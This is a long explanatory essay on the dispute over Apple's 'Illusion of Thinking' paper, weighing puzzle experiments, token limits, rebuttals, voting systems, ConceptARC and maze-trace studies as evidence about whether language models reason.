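As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning traces. Past a certain size, which differed by model, the traces became shorter again, although the models had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. The team called this counterintuitive and suggested that it reflected a fundamental limit on how much extra thinking can help.

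The decline is a real pattern, but token counts don't show why a model stopped writing. A model would write less if it could not see how to continue, or if it judged a list of a thousand moves not worth attempting. Reading the traces could distinguish the two cases. The team's automatic analysis looked only for lists of moves, so it would have missed a passage in which a model explained why it was giving up.

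The team used the simulator to check each solution it found in Claude's reasoning traces and noted where in the trace the solution appeared. On easy puzzles Claude often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones, a habit other researchers had named overthinking. With one to three disks, later solutions were less accurate than earlier ones. With four to seven disks they were slightly more accurate, and with eight or more almost none were right anywhere in the trace. In failed attempts, Claude often settled on an early wrong answer and spent the rest of its tokens on it.

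In the first of two traces in the appendix, a model has to move two disks, which takes three moves. It finds the solution at once and then repeats it six times. The repetition may not be pure waste, because the model also returns several times to what it treats as a typing error in the prompt's description of the goal.

The second trace is more damaging. With two actors and two agents, the model rejects legal crossings because it overlooks an agent who is still on the bank. It then accepts a crossing that leaves the first actor on the far side with the second agent and without his own. It checks the result, calls it correct and submits it. The team's standard prompt for this puzzle includes a complete, valid solution to the same two-pair problem as a worked example. If this run used that prompt, the model could have copied the solution, so its failure is easier to blame on bad checking than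 on a lack of stored patterns. That makes the trace better evidence of a weakness in reasoning than any of the accuracy figures, although it is a single trace chosen for display.

### Supplying the algorithm

In another test, the team added a short recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi, in pseudocode, to the usual prompt and told the models they could use it as a scratchpad. The team reasoned that this should help, because finding a solution should take much more computation than carrying one out. But accuracy was about the same, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

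The team's main evidence for the process claim was that the models did no better when given explicit steps, which the team argued a system able to follow them would have done. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor choice for this test because the models very probably knew the method already. The trace with two disks contains a description of the puzzle as a classic with a well-known algorithm, followed by the algorithm itself, which nobody had supplied. Giving a solver instructions it already knows should make little difference, whether or not it can reason. The result does suggest that the models had trouble carrying out the steps rather than discovering them. The team drew the same inference, and wrote that the models had trouble with consistent checking and execution as well as with finding a strategy.

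That narrower conclusion is close to Marcus's old argument about variables, since a procedure that works for seven disks but fails at eight does not work for every value. The team cited *The Algebraic Mind* at this point in the paper and called for more research on whether such models can manipulate symbols.

### Where the first errors came

The simulator also recorded the first illegal move in each failed solution. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude often made about 100 correct moves out of 1,023 before its first mistake. In River Crossing with three pairs, it went wrong at about move 4 of 11, even though it could solve Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves.

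Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, but the number of moves did not by itself determine where a model failed. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take roughly 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that take about 10. The team suggested that examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs are probably scarce on the web, so the models may not have seen or memorized them in training.

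If the models did well on the Tower of Hanoi because it was familiar, that supports the idea that success depends on familiar material, which is the robustness claim again. But it undercuts one of the team's stated reasons for using puzzles, which was to avoid the contamination found in mathematics tests, because the Tower of Hanoi would be contaminated too. A simpler difference between the two puzzles is that a fixed rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires a search through possible crossings, most of which break the safety rule. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared within weeks, made the general point that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty.

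The team also found that the first error sometimes came earlier in larger puzzles. Models went wrong before move 50 in some attempts with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 moves with eight. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that models do not apply one strategy consistently across sizes. These individual cases are weak evidence, because a solver that made one error every 150 moves on average, at every size, would go wrong before move 50 in more than a quarter of its attempts and get past move 100 in about half. The steep fall between seven and eight disks is better evidence of inconsistency.

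Reasoning models got further on average than their ordinary counterparts before the first error, but the point of failure varied more between attempts. On the largest puzzles, the ordinary models sometimes got further. The team concluded that lack of space or computation could not fully explain the failures, and that they reflected "fundamental limitations in how models maintain algorithmic consistency".

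### What the team concluded

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers. The first statement summarizes the data if "generalizable" means that a method that works at one puzzle size also works at the next. The second is a version of the missing-ingredient claim, and the experiments give it little support. They covered a handful of models from one period, and the point of collapse varied between those models. Training for reasoning had raised that point, and the data don't show that further training would stop raising it.

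The team did not say in advance how a fallible reasoner's accuracy should fall, or test people under the same conditions, so the collapse could not show whether the models were reasoning or matching patterns. The team did acknowledge that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and that it could not look inside the commercial models.

### The revised paper

Apple's researchers revised the paper in July and November 2025, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted it that year. They kept the title, the four puzzles and the phrase "complete accuracy collapse". They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, which critics had said were too long to write out, and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which critics had said were impossible to solve. They also changed an example of errors before move 50 from 15 disks to 12.

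These cuts do not affect the central results, because Claude's accuracy had already fallen to about zero at eight disks and at three pairs, both well within the remaining sizes. They do remove the most dramatic part of the original charts, where accuracy stayed at zero for many sizes that no model could have solved in the required format.

The wording also became a little more cautious. The June abstract, which is still on Apple's research site, ends by raising "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". Shojaee and colleagues dropped "crucial" and "true" from the revised abstract. They also changed their statement that the models reason inconsistently "across puzzles" to "across scales and problems", which includes failures within a single puzzle as its size changes.

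### Marcus's response

Apple's paper drew a quick and loud reaction. The investor Josh Wolfe wrote on X that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" the reasoning ability of language models, turning the name of the critic Gary Marcus into a verb. Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating". He said it amplified an argument he had been making since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He also credited Kambhampati, whose group had reported in 2024 that o1-preview did much worse on longer planning problems.

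Marcus's strongest comparison was with older software. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957, and first-year students still write such programs. If expensive modern systems can't do this reliably, Marcus argued, the chance that they will lead to artificial general intelligence seems "truly remote". He wrote that the paper's most fundamental lesson was that language models are no substitute for such programs. As with o1 and the planning program Fast Downward, that is a reason to choose the program, but it is little evidence of which system can reason.

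Marcus himself raised the objection that many people would also make mistakes with eight disks. Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, had told him that the argument allowed for human limits but held that the models' process, judging by their thoughts, "is not logical and intelligent". He pointed to the test in which the team supplied the algorithm. Marcus's own answer was that general intelligence should combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of computers, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory has less excuse than a person. This is a demanding standard for a system that one would trust with infrastructure, but a system could fail it and still reason, as people do.

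Kambhampati was milder than Marcus. In a message Marcus published, Kambhampati said the models' failure to learn any single algorithm reliably was "not a complete deal killer on their use", and described the models as learning to approximate the way an algorithm unfolds.

### Press coverage and claims beyond the paper

Marcus took the case to a general audience in the Guardian. His article, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, said the paper had all but eviscerated the idea that these models can reason reliably. The word "reliably" keeps that claim close to the evidence, but the headline goes beyond it. In his newsletter, Marcus had said that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi with practice, but he cited no experiment. A child would also be moving real disks rather than dictating a perfect list of 255 moves. Claude solved the five-disk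 puzzle almost every time, so it could do most of the versions a child is likely to manage.

Other outlets repeated the comparison. Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles* described the models as "stumped by simple children's games". The headline of Çelebi's *Apple's quiet AI lab reveals how large models fake thinking* (2025) presented a finding about accuracy as evidence that the models pretend to think, which the experiments do not show.

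Some reports were more careful. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) asked whether reasoning models can reason, answered "Sure, up to a point", and noted that several rebuttals had already appeared. The summary in InfoQ's *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) described a limit to how far the models scale. In Ars Technica's *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly “reason” through problems* (2025), Edwards wrote that the models' outputs were consistent with pattern matching from training data, and he connected the result to the low scores on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. That wording is fair, but ordinary execution errors would also be consistent with much of the same data.

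The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the paper had received far more attention than it deserved. He had skimmed it and saw it as a more thorough example of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. He attributed the excitement to the title, which appealed to people who already considered the technology overrated. The title probably does account for much of the attention, since few people outside the field would have read a paper with the same charts called "Accuracy of five models on four puzzles".

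Within days, Marcus answered the rebuttals in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. He wrote that what Apple had said "still looks to be basically correct" and compared it with the drop in scores that he and Davis had noted on contest problems tested within hours of their release. Language models, he wrote, were great on familiar problems with no wrinkles and suspect on anything else. A year later, Quanta Magazine discussed Apple's paper alongside the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025. It called Apple's critique prominent and credible, then asked what would count as a sign of real reasoning if those medals did not.

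## June 2025 to 2026: Whether the puzzle collapse was a failure of reasoning

Critics of Apple's puzzle experiments objected that the test itself had caused the failures. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), also circulated as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, was the reply that later studies took up most often. Alex Lawsen ran its experiments and credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He argued that long solutions ran into output limits, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the models knew the method but declined to write out thousands of moves. Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix to the revised paper, and other teams re-ran the puzzles with changes to test the objections.

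### Room for the answer

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, and the models could write at most 64,000 tokens. Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move. At that rate, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, but 13 disks take about 82,000, which exceeds the limit.

The token limit can't explain why accuracy collapsed at eight disks. The eight-disk solution has 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens, so a model could write it out 25 times before reaching the limit. Lawsen conceded that for most models the collapse came well before the limit.

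An earlier version of his comment had put the limit much lower. It assumed that a model writes out all its moves so far again at every step of its thinking, which takes 10(1 + 2 + … + *M*) = 5*M*(*M* + 1) tokens for *M* moves. The 127 moves for seven disks would take about 81,000 tokens, so the models would have run out of tokens at the point where Claude began to struggle. Readers pointed out that the models don't work this way and go straight to the final list when a solution is long. A later experiment in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) supports them. It allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models only 30,000 tokens, and no answer hit that limit, even with eight disks.

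Apple's researchers dropped the largest puzzles and answered that the models go wrong long before they reach the output limit. With eight disks, the first mistake typically comes around move 40 or 50 (the appendix gives both figures), no more than about 500 tokens into the list of moves. Lawsen was right about puzzles with 13 or more disks, but the output limit does not explain the collapse at eight.

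### Faults in two of the puzzles

Apple's researchers gave the boat three places in all the larger River Crossing puzzles. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) set out which puzzles have a solution in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. A boat with four or more places can take any number of pairs across, but a smaller boat with *k* places can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs, which is three pairs for two places and five for three. Apple's puzzles with six or more pairs were therefore impossible, and the models scored zero on them whatever they wrote.

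Apple's reply did not quite admit this. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that the puzzle changes considerably from six pairs on, because the best boat then holds four, and that such puzzles are less suitable for testing planning. They argued that the finding still stands because the models mostly failed from three pairs on.

Lawsen had gone further and claimed that the models were scored zero for recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable, but he quoted no answer in which a model did so. The models may not have noticed, since in the 2024 planning tests o1-preview had produced complete plans for more than half of a set of impossible Blocksworld problems.

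Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, most of whom work at the Spanish National Research Council, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with 10 attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with the two-place boat, where Claude had failed with three pairs. It also reliably solved puzzles with a four-place boat and up to 100 pairs.

The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. In a four-place boat, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Every actor always has their own agent with them, so no crossing can break the safety rule, and 197 crossings are enough for 100 pairs. This doesn't work in a three-place boat because two pairs don't fit. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a three-place boat, where very few sequences of crossings are safe. Still, Gemini could write a list of nearly 200 crossings without a mistake, so length alone did not make it fail.

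Apple's researchers had interpreted the failure with three pairs as a sign that frontier reasoning models are weak at checking constraints. The results from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading reasoning model of 2025, suggest that the weakness was specific to particular models.

Lawsen found a smaller fault in Blocks World. The original prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding a valid sequence is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the puzzles grow. A model that followed the instructions might have used its tokens looking for a shorter answer than the simulator required. The revised paper dropped the word "minimum" from the prompt, but the replies to critics do not mention the change, and nobody has measured how much the word mattered.

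### Stopping early

Since the output limit could not explain the collapse at eight disks, Lawsen proposed that the models chose to stop. He quoted an output that an X user got when re-running the test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." If a model can work out the method but stops before writing out a thousand moves, its answer doesn't show that it can't reason, yet Apple's simulator would have marked that answer wrong. Choosing to stop would also explain why the reasoning traces became shorter on the largest puzzles.

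Apple's evidence about first mistakes counts against this explanation. A model that stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list, whereas an illegal move 40 moves into the solution is an error. The evidence would be stronger if the reply had separated lists that broke a rule from lists that ended early. Shojaee and colleagues also analyzed only answers in the requested format, so they may have excluded some refusals.

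Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether Gemini failed because it was reluctant to write long answers. They asked it for only the next few moves, then sent a new request starting from the position it had reached, and repeated this until it solved the puzzle or made a mistake. They ran 10 attempts at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini's success rate fell as the puzzles grew, and it failed consistently from about eight disks, so reluctance to write a long answer was not the main cause of its failures. But even with the task split into short requests, Gemini still had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right.

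### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy, with answers of under 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. Lawsen concluded that the models' reasoning was intact, but he gave no success rates and said in a footnote that his budget did not allow enough trials for a reliable sample.

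The puzzle's recursive plan takes only a few lines of code, which makes the result believable but also weak evidence of reasoning. As Apple's researchers pointed out, the program is a standard exercise that a model could write from memory. The same familiarity had weakened their own test, which supplied the algorithm.

Shojaee and colleagues defended their ban on tools, such as a program interpreter, by describing a student who complains about having to integrate by hand when software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. This is a good reason to ban tools if the question is what a model can do alone.

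They also cited John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding them, to argue that a system can use tools well without understanding the problem. But the person in the room carries out a procedure by hand, which is also what Apple's test required of the models. If following rules correctly doesn't show understanding, a perfect list of 1,023 moves wouldn't show it either.

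Finally, they asked how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. In Lawsen's small test, models wrote a correct program to produce a solution far too long for them to write out, though the program was simple. In *LEAD*, a 2026 paper from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple itself, Pushkin and Abbé took Lawsen's and Apple's results together as evidence that planning and execution are separate abilities, and that execution is often the one that fails.

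Tools can hide large differences between models. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested 101 models on freshly generated problems, and their hardest group includes the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and logic puzzles. The shares of this group that four models solved, in percent, were:

| Model | No tools | Running code | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 71.7 |
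| GPT-5-mini | 41.4 | 62.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3 | 48.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

Without tools, GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems as GPT-5-nano, but with all the tools the two were nearly equal. A model's score with tools is therefore a poor guide to what it can do without them. This supports Apple's decision to ban tools, though someone who only wants the puzzle solved has no reason to ban them.

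### A steady rate of slips

A simpler explanation is that a model makes an occasional slip, and a longer list gives it more chances to do so. Dziri and colleagues had used this argument for chains of steps in general. If a model gets 1% of its moves wrong, independently of one another, its chances in the Tower of Hanoi are:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
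| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, so a chart of success against the number of disks shows a sudden drop even though the solver's error rate per move is the same at ten disks as at five. A collapse is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model's method stops working at a certain size. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) made the same point in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*: an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be excellent on an ordinary test, but it makes failure almost certain on a task with many thousands of steps.

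Lawsen and Apple's researchers both rejected this explanation. Lawsen calculated that a model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error, but he thought such arguments assumed that models cannot recognize and adapt to their own limitations.

Apple's objection rested on an experiment with temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks at temperature zero. At the normal setting it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and none at nine. In Blocks World, it failed at four blocks at temperature zero, while at the normal setting it solved 44.1% at that size and didn't fail completely until 30 blocks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that random sampling was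 not the main cause of the collapse.

The experiment rules out less than they suggested. Setting the temperature to zero removes mistakes that come from an unlucky draw, but not those in which the most probable token is wrong. The experiment also provides little information about success rates. The Tower of Hanoi has one starting position for each number of disks, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so 25 attempts amount to little more than one. A model that succeeds 18.2% of the time would fail a single attempt more than 80% of the time.

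R1's results at the normal setting fit a constant error rate per move quite well. A model that succeeds 18.2% of the time over 255 moves would get about 0.67% of its moves wrong. At that error rate, it would succeed 3.3% of the time at nine disks and would have a 43% chance of failing all 25 attempts.

Other results do not fit a constant error rate per move. If the first mistake with eight disks typically comes around move 40 or 50, the error rate at that size must be about 2% per move. At that rate, only 53% of attempts with five disks would succeed, but Claude solved nearly all of them. The error rate must therefore have risen as the puzzles grew. Lawsen's readers noticed that models go straight to the final list when the solution is long, which may make them less careful, but nobody has tested that explanation.

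A small error rate also can't explain failures on short solutions. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 crossings, so a model that got 1% of moves wrong would solve it 90% of the time. Claude failed it, often going wrong at the fourth crossing. In Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves. A model with the same error rate would solve that puzzle 79% of the time.

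The test with the supplied algorithm is harder to interpret. Supplying the algorithm did not help the models solve the Tower of Hanoi, as would be expected if they already knew the method but made slips in carrying it out. To answer the objection that the models had memorized that method, Apple's researchers repeated the test with the less familiar Checker Jumping puzzle and again saw no meaningful improvement. They took this as a sign of a more fundamental failure, because the models now only had to carry out the steps.

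But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search. It tries each legal move in turn, follows it until it gets stuck, then goes back. A model that follows this algorithm still has to discover the solution and may have to write out many dead ends. Pushkin and Abbé later supplied a direct rule, which is to make any legal move that avoids three dead-end patterns on the board. Giving a model this rule is a much better test of whether it can follow instructions.

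### One move at a time

If slips cause the collapse, a system that catches them should solve larger puzzles before failing. Meyerson and colleagues built such a system and reported that it solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million steps, without an error. According to Pushkin and Abbé, the system splits the task into very small pieces for separate model calls, discards suspicious answers, and collects votes on each step until one answer leads by a set margin.

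Voting works well when mistakes are rare and independent. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *q* and that all the wrong votes agree on the same wrong move. With a margin of *k* votes, the wrong move wins with probability

1 / (1 + (*q* / (1 − *q*))^*k*).

If each vote is right 99% of the time and a move needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong move wins about once in a million decisions. Solving 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of a perfect solution is about 34%. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. Without voting, it would be practically zero.

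The million-step result is good evidence that the model usually rated the right move highest. It is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, because the surrounding system divides the work and counts the votes. That arrangement resembles the hybrid of neural networks and conventional software that Marcus had recommended.

Working one move at a time doesn't always help. Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended thinking, move the disks by calling a tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and reported the new position each time, and the models could see all their earlier moves. They collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole list of moves at once, and they tended to cycle through the same positions. At eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated the move it had made there before about 40% of the time.

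Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw much the same when two copies of Gemini took turns at the puzzle. The pair began to struggle at four disks, and in most attempts they moved disks legally back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

In Su and colleagues' experiment, the tool enforced the rules and tracked the position, so neither illegal moves nor losing track of the position can explain the failures. The models chose legal moves that did not lead to a solution. Almost every position in the Tower of Hanoi allows three legal moves, and a simple rule finds the right one. A player moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and makes the only other legal move in between. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. A model that followed this rule from the start could never loop.

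Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one. As the puzzles grew, the models' choices became less like either player's. The researchers concluded that apparent reasoning ability is "largely a byproduct of high-probability mode following", meaning that a model sticks to its most probable course of action and succeeds when that happens to be correct.

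This is a claim about process, and the evidence for it is thin. The interactive test covered one puzzle and two ordinary models, with only one run per setting. Repetition also doesn't show that a model is matching patterns, because a reasoner with a faulty method would make the same wrong choice each time it reached the same position.

Pushkin and Abbé's work suggests why one arrangement succeeded and the other didn't. They compared several ways of dividing up a long task and concluded that reliability came mainly from isolating each step from the others, not just from keeping the text short. Su and colleagues' models worked in a single conversation that included every earlier move.

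### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Pushkin and Abbé also measured how often models fail at each step. They tested o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at a low reasoning setting, and two open reasoning models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking. None had tools, and every prompt included a strategy that solves the puzzle. In the basic version, each call supplied only the current position besides the strategy, and asked for one move and the resulting position.

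In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was low at every step and never exceeded 8% with up to 12 disks. This is close to the steady error rate of the simple calculation, which explains why voting worked so well on this puzzle. Most of the model's mistakes were wrong choices of move.

In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models almost never failed on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few. This pattern began at 12 checkers of each color for o4-mini and appeared at 15 for GPT-5.2. The models usually chose the right move and then wrote down the new position incorrectly. In the researchers' examples, o4-mini omits one checker from a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 adds one to a long row of blue ones.

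Voting can't repair such a step. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting with a margin of three picks the right answer only 23% of the time. An average error rate can also obscure a few bad steps. A model that never fails on 194 of the 195 moves for 13 checkers but gets the remaining one wrong 60% of the time has an average error rate of 0.3%. Voting would nearly eliminate those errors if they were spread evenly, but it makes the model worse if they are all the same mistake on one step.

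Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to ask for the next eight moves instead of one whenever the votes disagreed, and to count predictions from requests that had started one step earlier. At its worst step with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when the request began at that step, 74% of the time when it began one step earlier, and every time when it began two steps earlier. GPT-5.2 could evidently do the step, but how reliably it did so depended on where the request began.

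With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 80% of its attempts with 17 checkers of each color, which takes 323 moves, and Qwen3 solved it in 60% with 16. o4-mini solved 100% at 11 checkers, 56% at 12 and 76% at 13. The models in Apple's tests had collapsed at four, but they had to work without the direct rule and write everything in one answer. GPT-5.2 used about 43.5 million tokens for each solution at 17 checkers, or roughly 135,000 per move.

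These results support part of Apple's original argument, since the errors in Checker Jumping were systematic and a steady error rate cannot explain them. But they don't support a general barrier to reasoning, because the models mostly made errors at different steps, and the typical mistake was miscounting a row of identical letters. Pushkin and Abbé linked this to a known difficulty that such networks have in copying long runs of one symbol. They suggested numbering each checker, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but did not test this. If numbering removed the errors, the notation would explain part of the collapse in Checker Jumping.

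### Other puzzles and newer models

Srivastava and colleagues excluded from BeyondBench any problem whose solution would not fit in a model's output. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, this limited the Tower of Hanoi to eight disks. The collapse still appeared, with most open models doing well on three to five disks and failing completely on six or more. With seven disks, reasoning models typically made their first mistake at move 89 of 127 and ordinary models at move 23, so training for reasoning delayed the mistake but did not prevent it.

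Larger problems did not always defeat the models. On puzzles where the solver must work out which digit each letter stands for, the accuracy of OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Longer words give the solver more clues, whereas extra disks in the Tower of Hanoi only add moves. When the model had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points matched, its accuracy fell only from 100% to 77% as the network grew from 12 points to 40. These results are evidence against a single level of complexity beyond which such models stop reasoning.

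Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless concluded that unaided reasoning is a fundamental bottleneck "that cannot be overcome through scaling alone", which is a missing-ingredient claim. Their main evidence was that most open models leveled off at 30% to 35% on the hardest group of problems, regardless of size. But GPT-OSS solved 52.1% of that group with 20 billion parameters and 59.4% with 120 billion, while Qwen2.5, an older ordinary model with 72 billion, solved 33.4%. Size alone seems to bring little improvement, but GPT-OSS's much better scores suggest that training can supply much of what the other models lacked, which weakens the claim that the bottleneck is fundamental.

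Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, has said that the company's models from GPT-5.5 onward no longer have the collapse problem. None of these puzzle studies tests that claim, because the newest model in any of them is GPT-5.2.

In planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions without tools, which is longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. This is the closest independent evidence, but one such plan does not show how often a model would succeed on Apple's puzzles.

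## 2025–2026: From wrong answers to the wrong process

The dispute over Apple's puzzles was mostly about wrong answers, but in the same period other researchers were asking whether models had reached right answers by reasoning. Work at the Santa Fe Institute illustrates the change. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning still separated people from the best AI systems. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that OpenAI's o3 did slightly better than people on the same family of puzzles, but they objected that it had often solved them in an unintended way.

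This process claim mixes three questions: whether a model's written reasoning trace accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether that computation is reasoning, and whether the answers are reliable. Someone who uses the models may care only about the third. A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Most of the research since 2024 has been about traces.

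### Right answers from unintended rules

Each of the Santa Fe puzzles, called ConceptARC, shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The 480 puzzles test 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside. Beger and colleagues gave them to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both as images and as text with a digit for each color. They asked for the rule in words and the finished grid. They then read each rule and classified it as the intended one, a different one that also fit the examples, or one that did not fit.

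These are the results in percent for models with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment that used only images.

| Solver | Correct, text | Correct, images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | about 27 (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | about 27 (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | about 19 (text) |
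| People | – | 73 | about 7 (images) |

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number and remove the first two. That rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle. Claude proposed taking the values that appear least often and returning the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

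The digits were meant only as labels, and people looking at an image never see them, so some of these shortcuts were available only to the models. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use the same shortcuts if given digits, which nobody has tested. The human figure is also uncertain, because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. The human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, if all of those rules were unintended, but about 9% if they divided like the rest. The gap between people and o3 is therefore probably real.

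The study is good evidence that a model's score on such puzzles overstates how often it found the designers' idea. It is weaker evidence that the models do not reason, since working out a rule that fits every example is a kind of reasoning. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the intended ones, not as incorrect. With images, the scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated that rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The three models were among the best of mid-2025, but the team did not test their highest reasoning settings or any newer model.

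An unintended rule can work on one grid of a puzzle and fail on the next. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), by Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, including two of the Santa Fe researchers, measured how often models solve some versions of a puzzle but not others. The team generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to eight open reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

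Slips explain some of that difference. A model that always knew the rule but spoiled one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time. But it would solve 90% of the grids, far more than Qwen did, so Qwen probably often had a wrong or partial rule. The team also trained a network with 18 million parameters on these puzzles alone. With three examples of each puzzle, it completed all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples, for 58%. This network is very different from a language model, but its results suggest that part of the difficulty is learning a rule from so few examples. The study did not test any closed commercial models.

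### Traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group investigated what traces contribute to an answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search program called A* at work on it, and the path to the goal. A* gives every cell it reaches the score

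*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It then explores the cell with the lowest score. A cell that is five steps from the start, and four columns and three rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. Because the procedure is exact, a program can check every operation in a trace that the network writes. The group considers this nearly impossible for the long English traces of commercial models.

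For other networks, the team shuffled the traces, so that every maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The researchers tested each network on new mazes of the kind it had trained on. The shares solved, in percent, were:

| Traces in the training data | Mazes without loops | Maps that may have loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | – |
| Correct | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| From a different maze | 83.3 | 89.1 |

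The networks trained on irrelevant traces did as well as those trained on correct ones, or much better. They also produced irrelevant traces, none of which was valid for the maze being solved. The researchers concluded that the benefit of a trace does not come from the meaning a reader finds in it.

The networks trained on correct traces also sometimes reached the goal after an invalid trace. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths followed a fully valid trace, and on the other maps 81.1% did. One bad operation makes a whole trace invalid, so even rare errors can invalidate many traces. With an error in one operation out of 2,000, a trace of 400 operations would be valid only 82% of the time.

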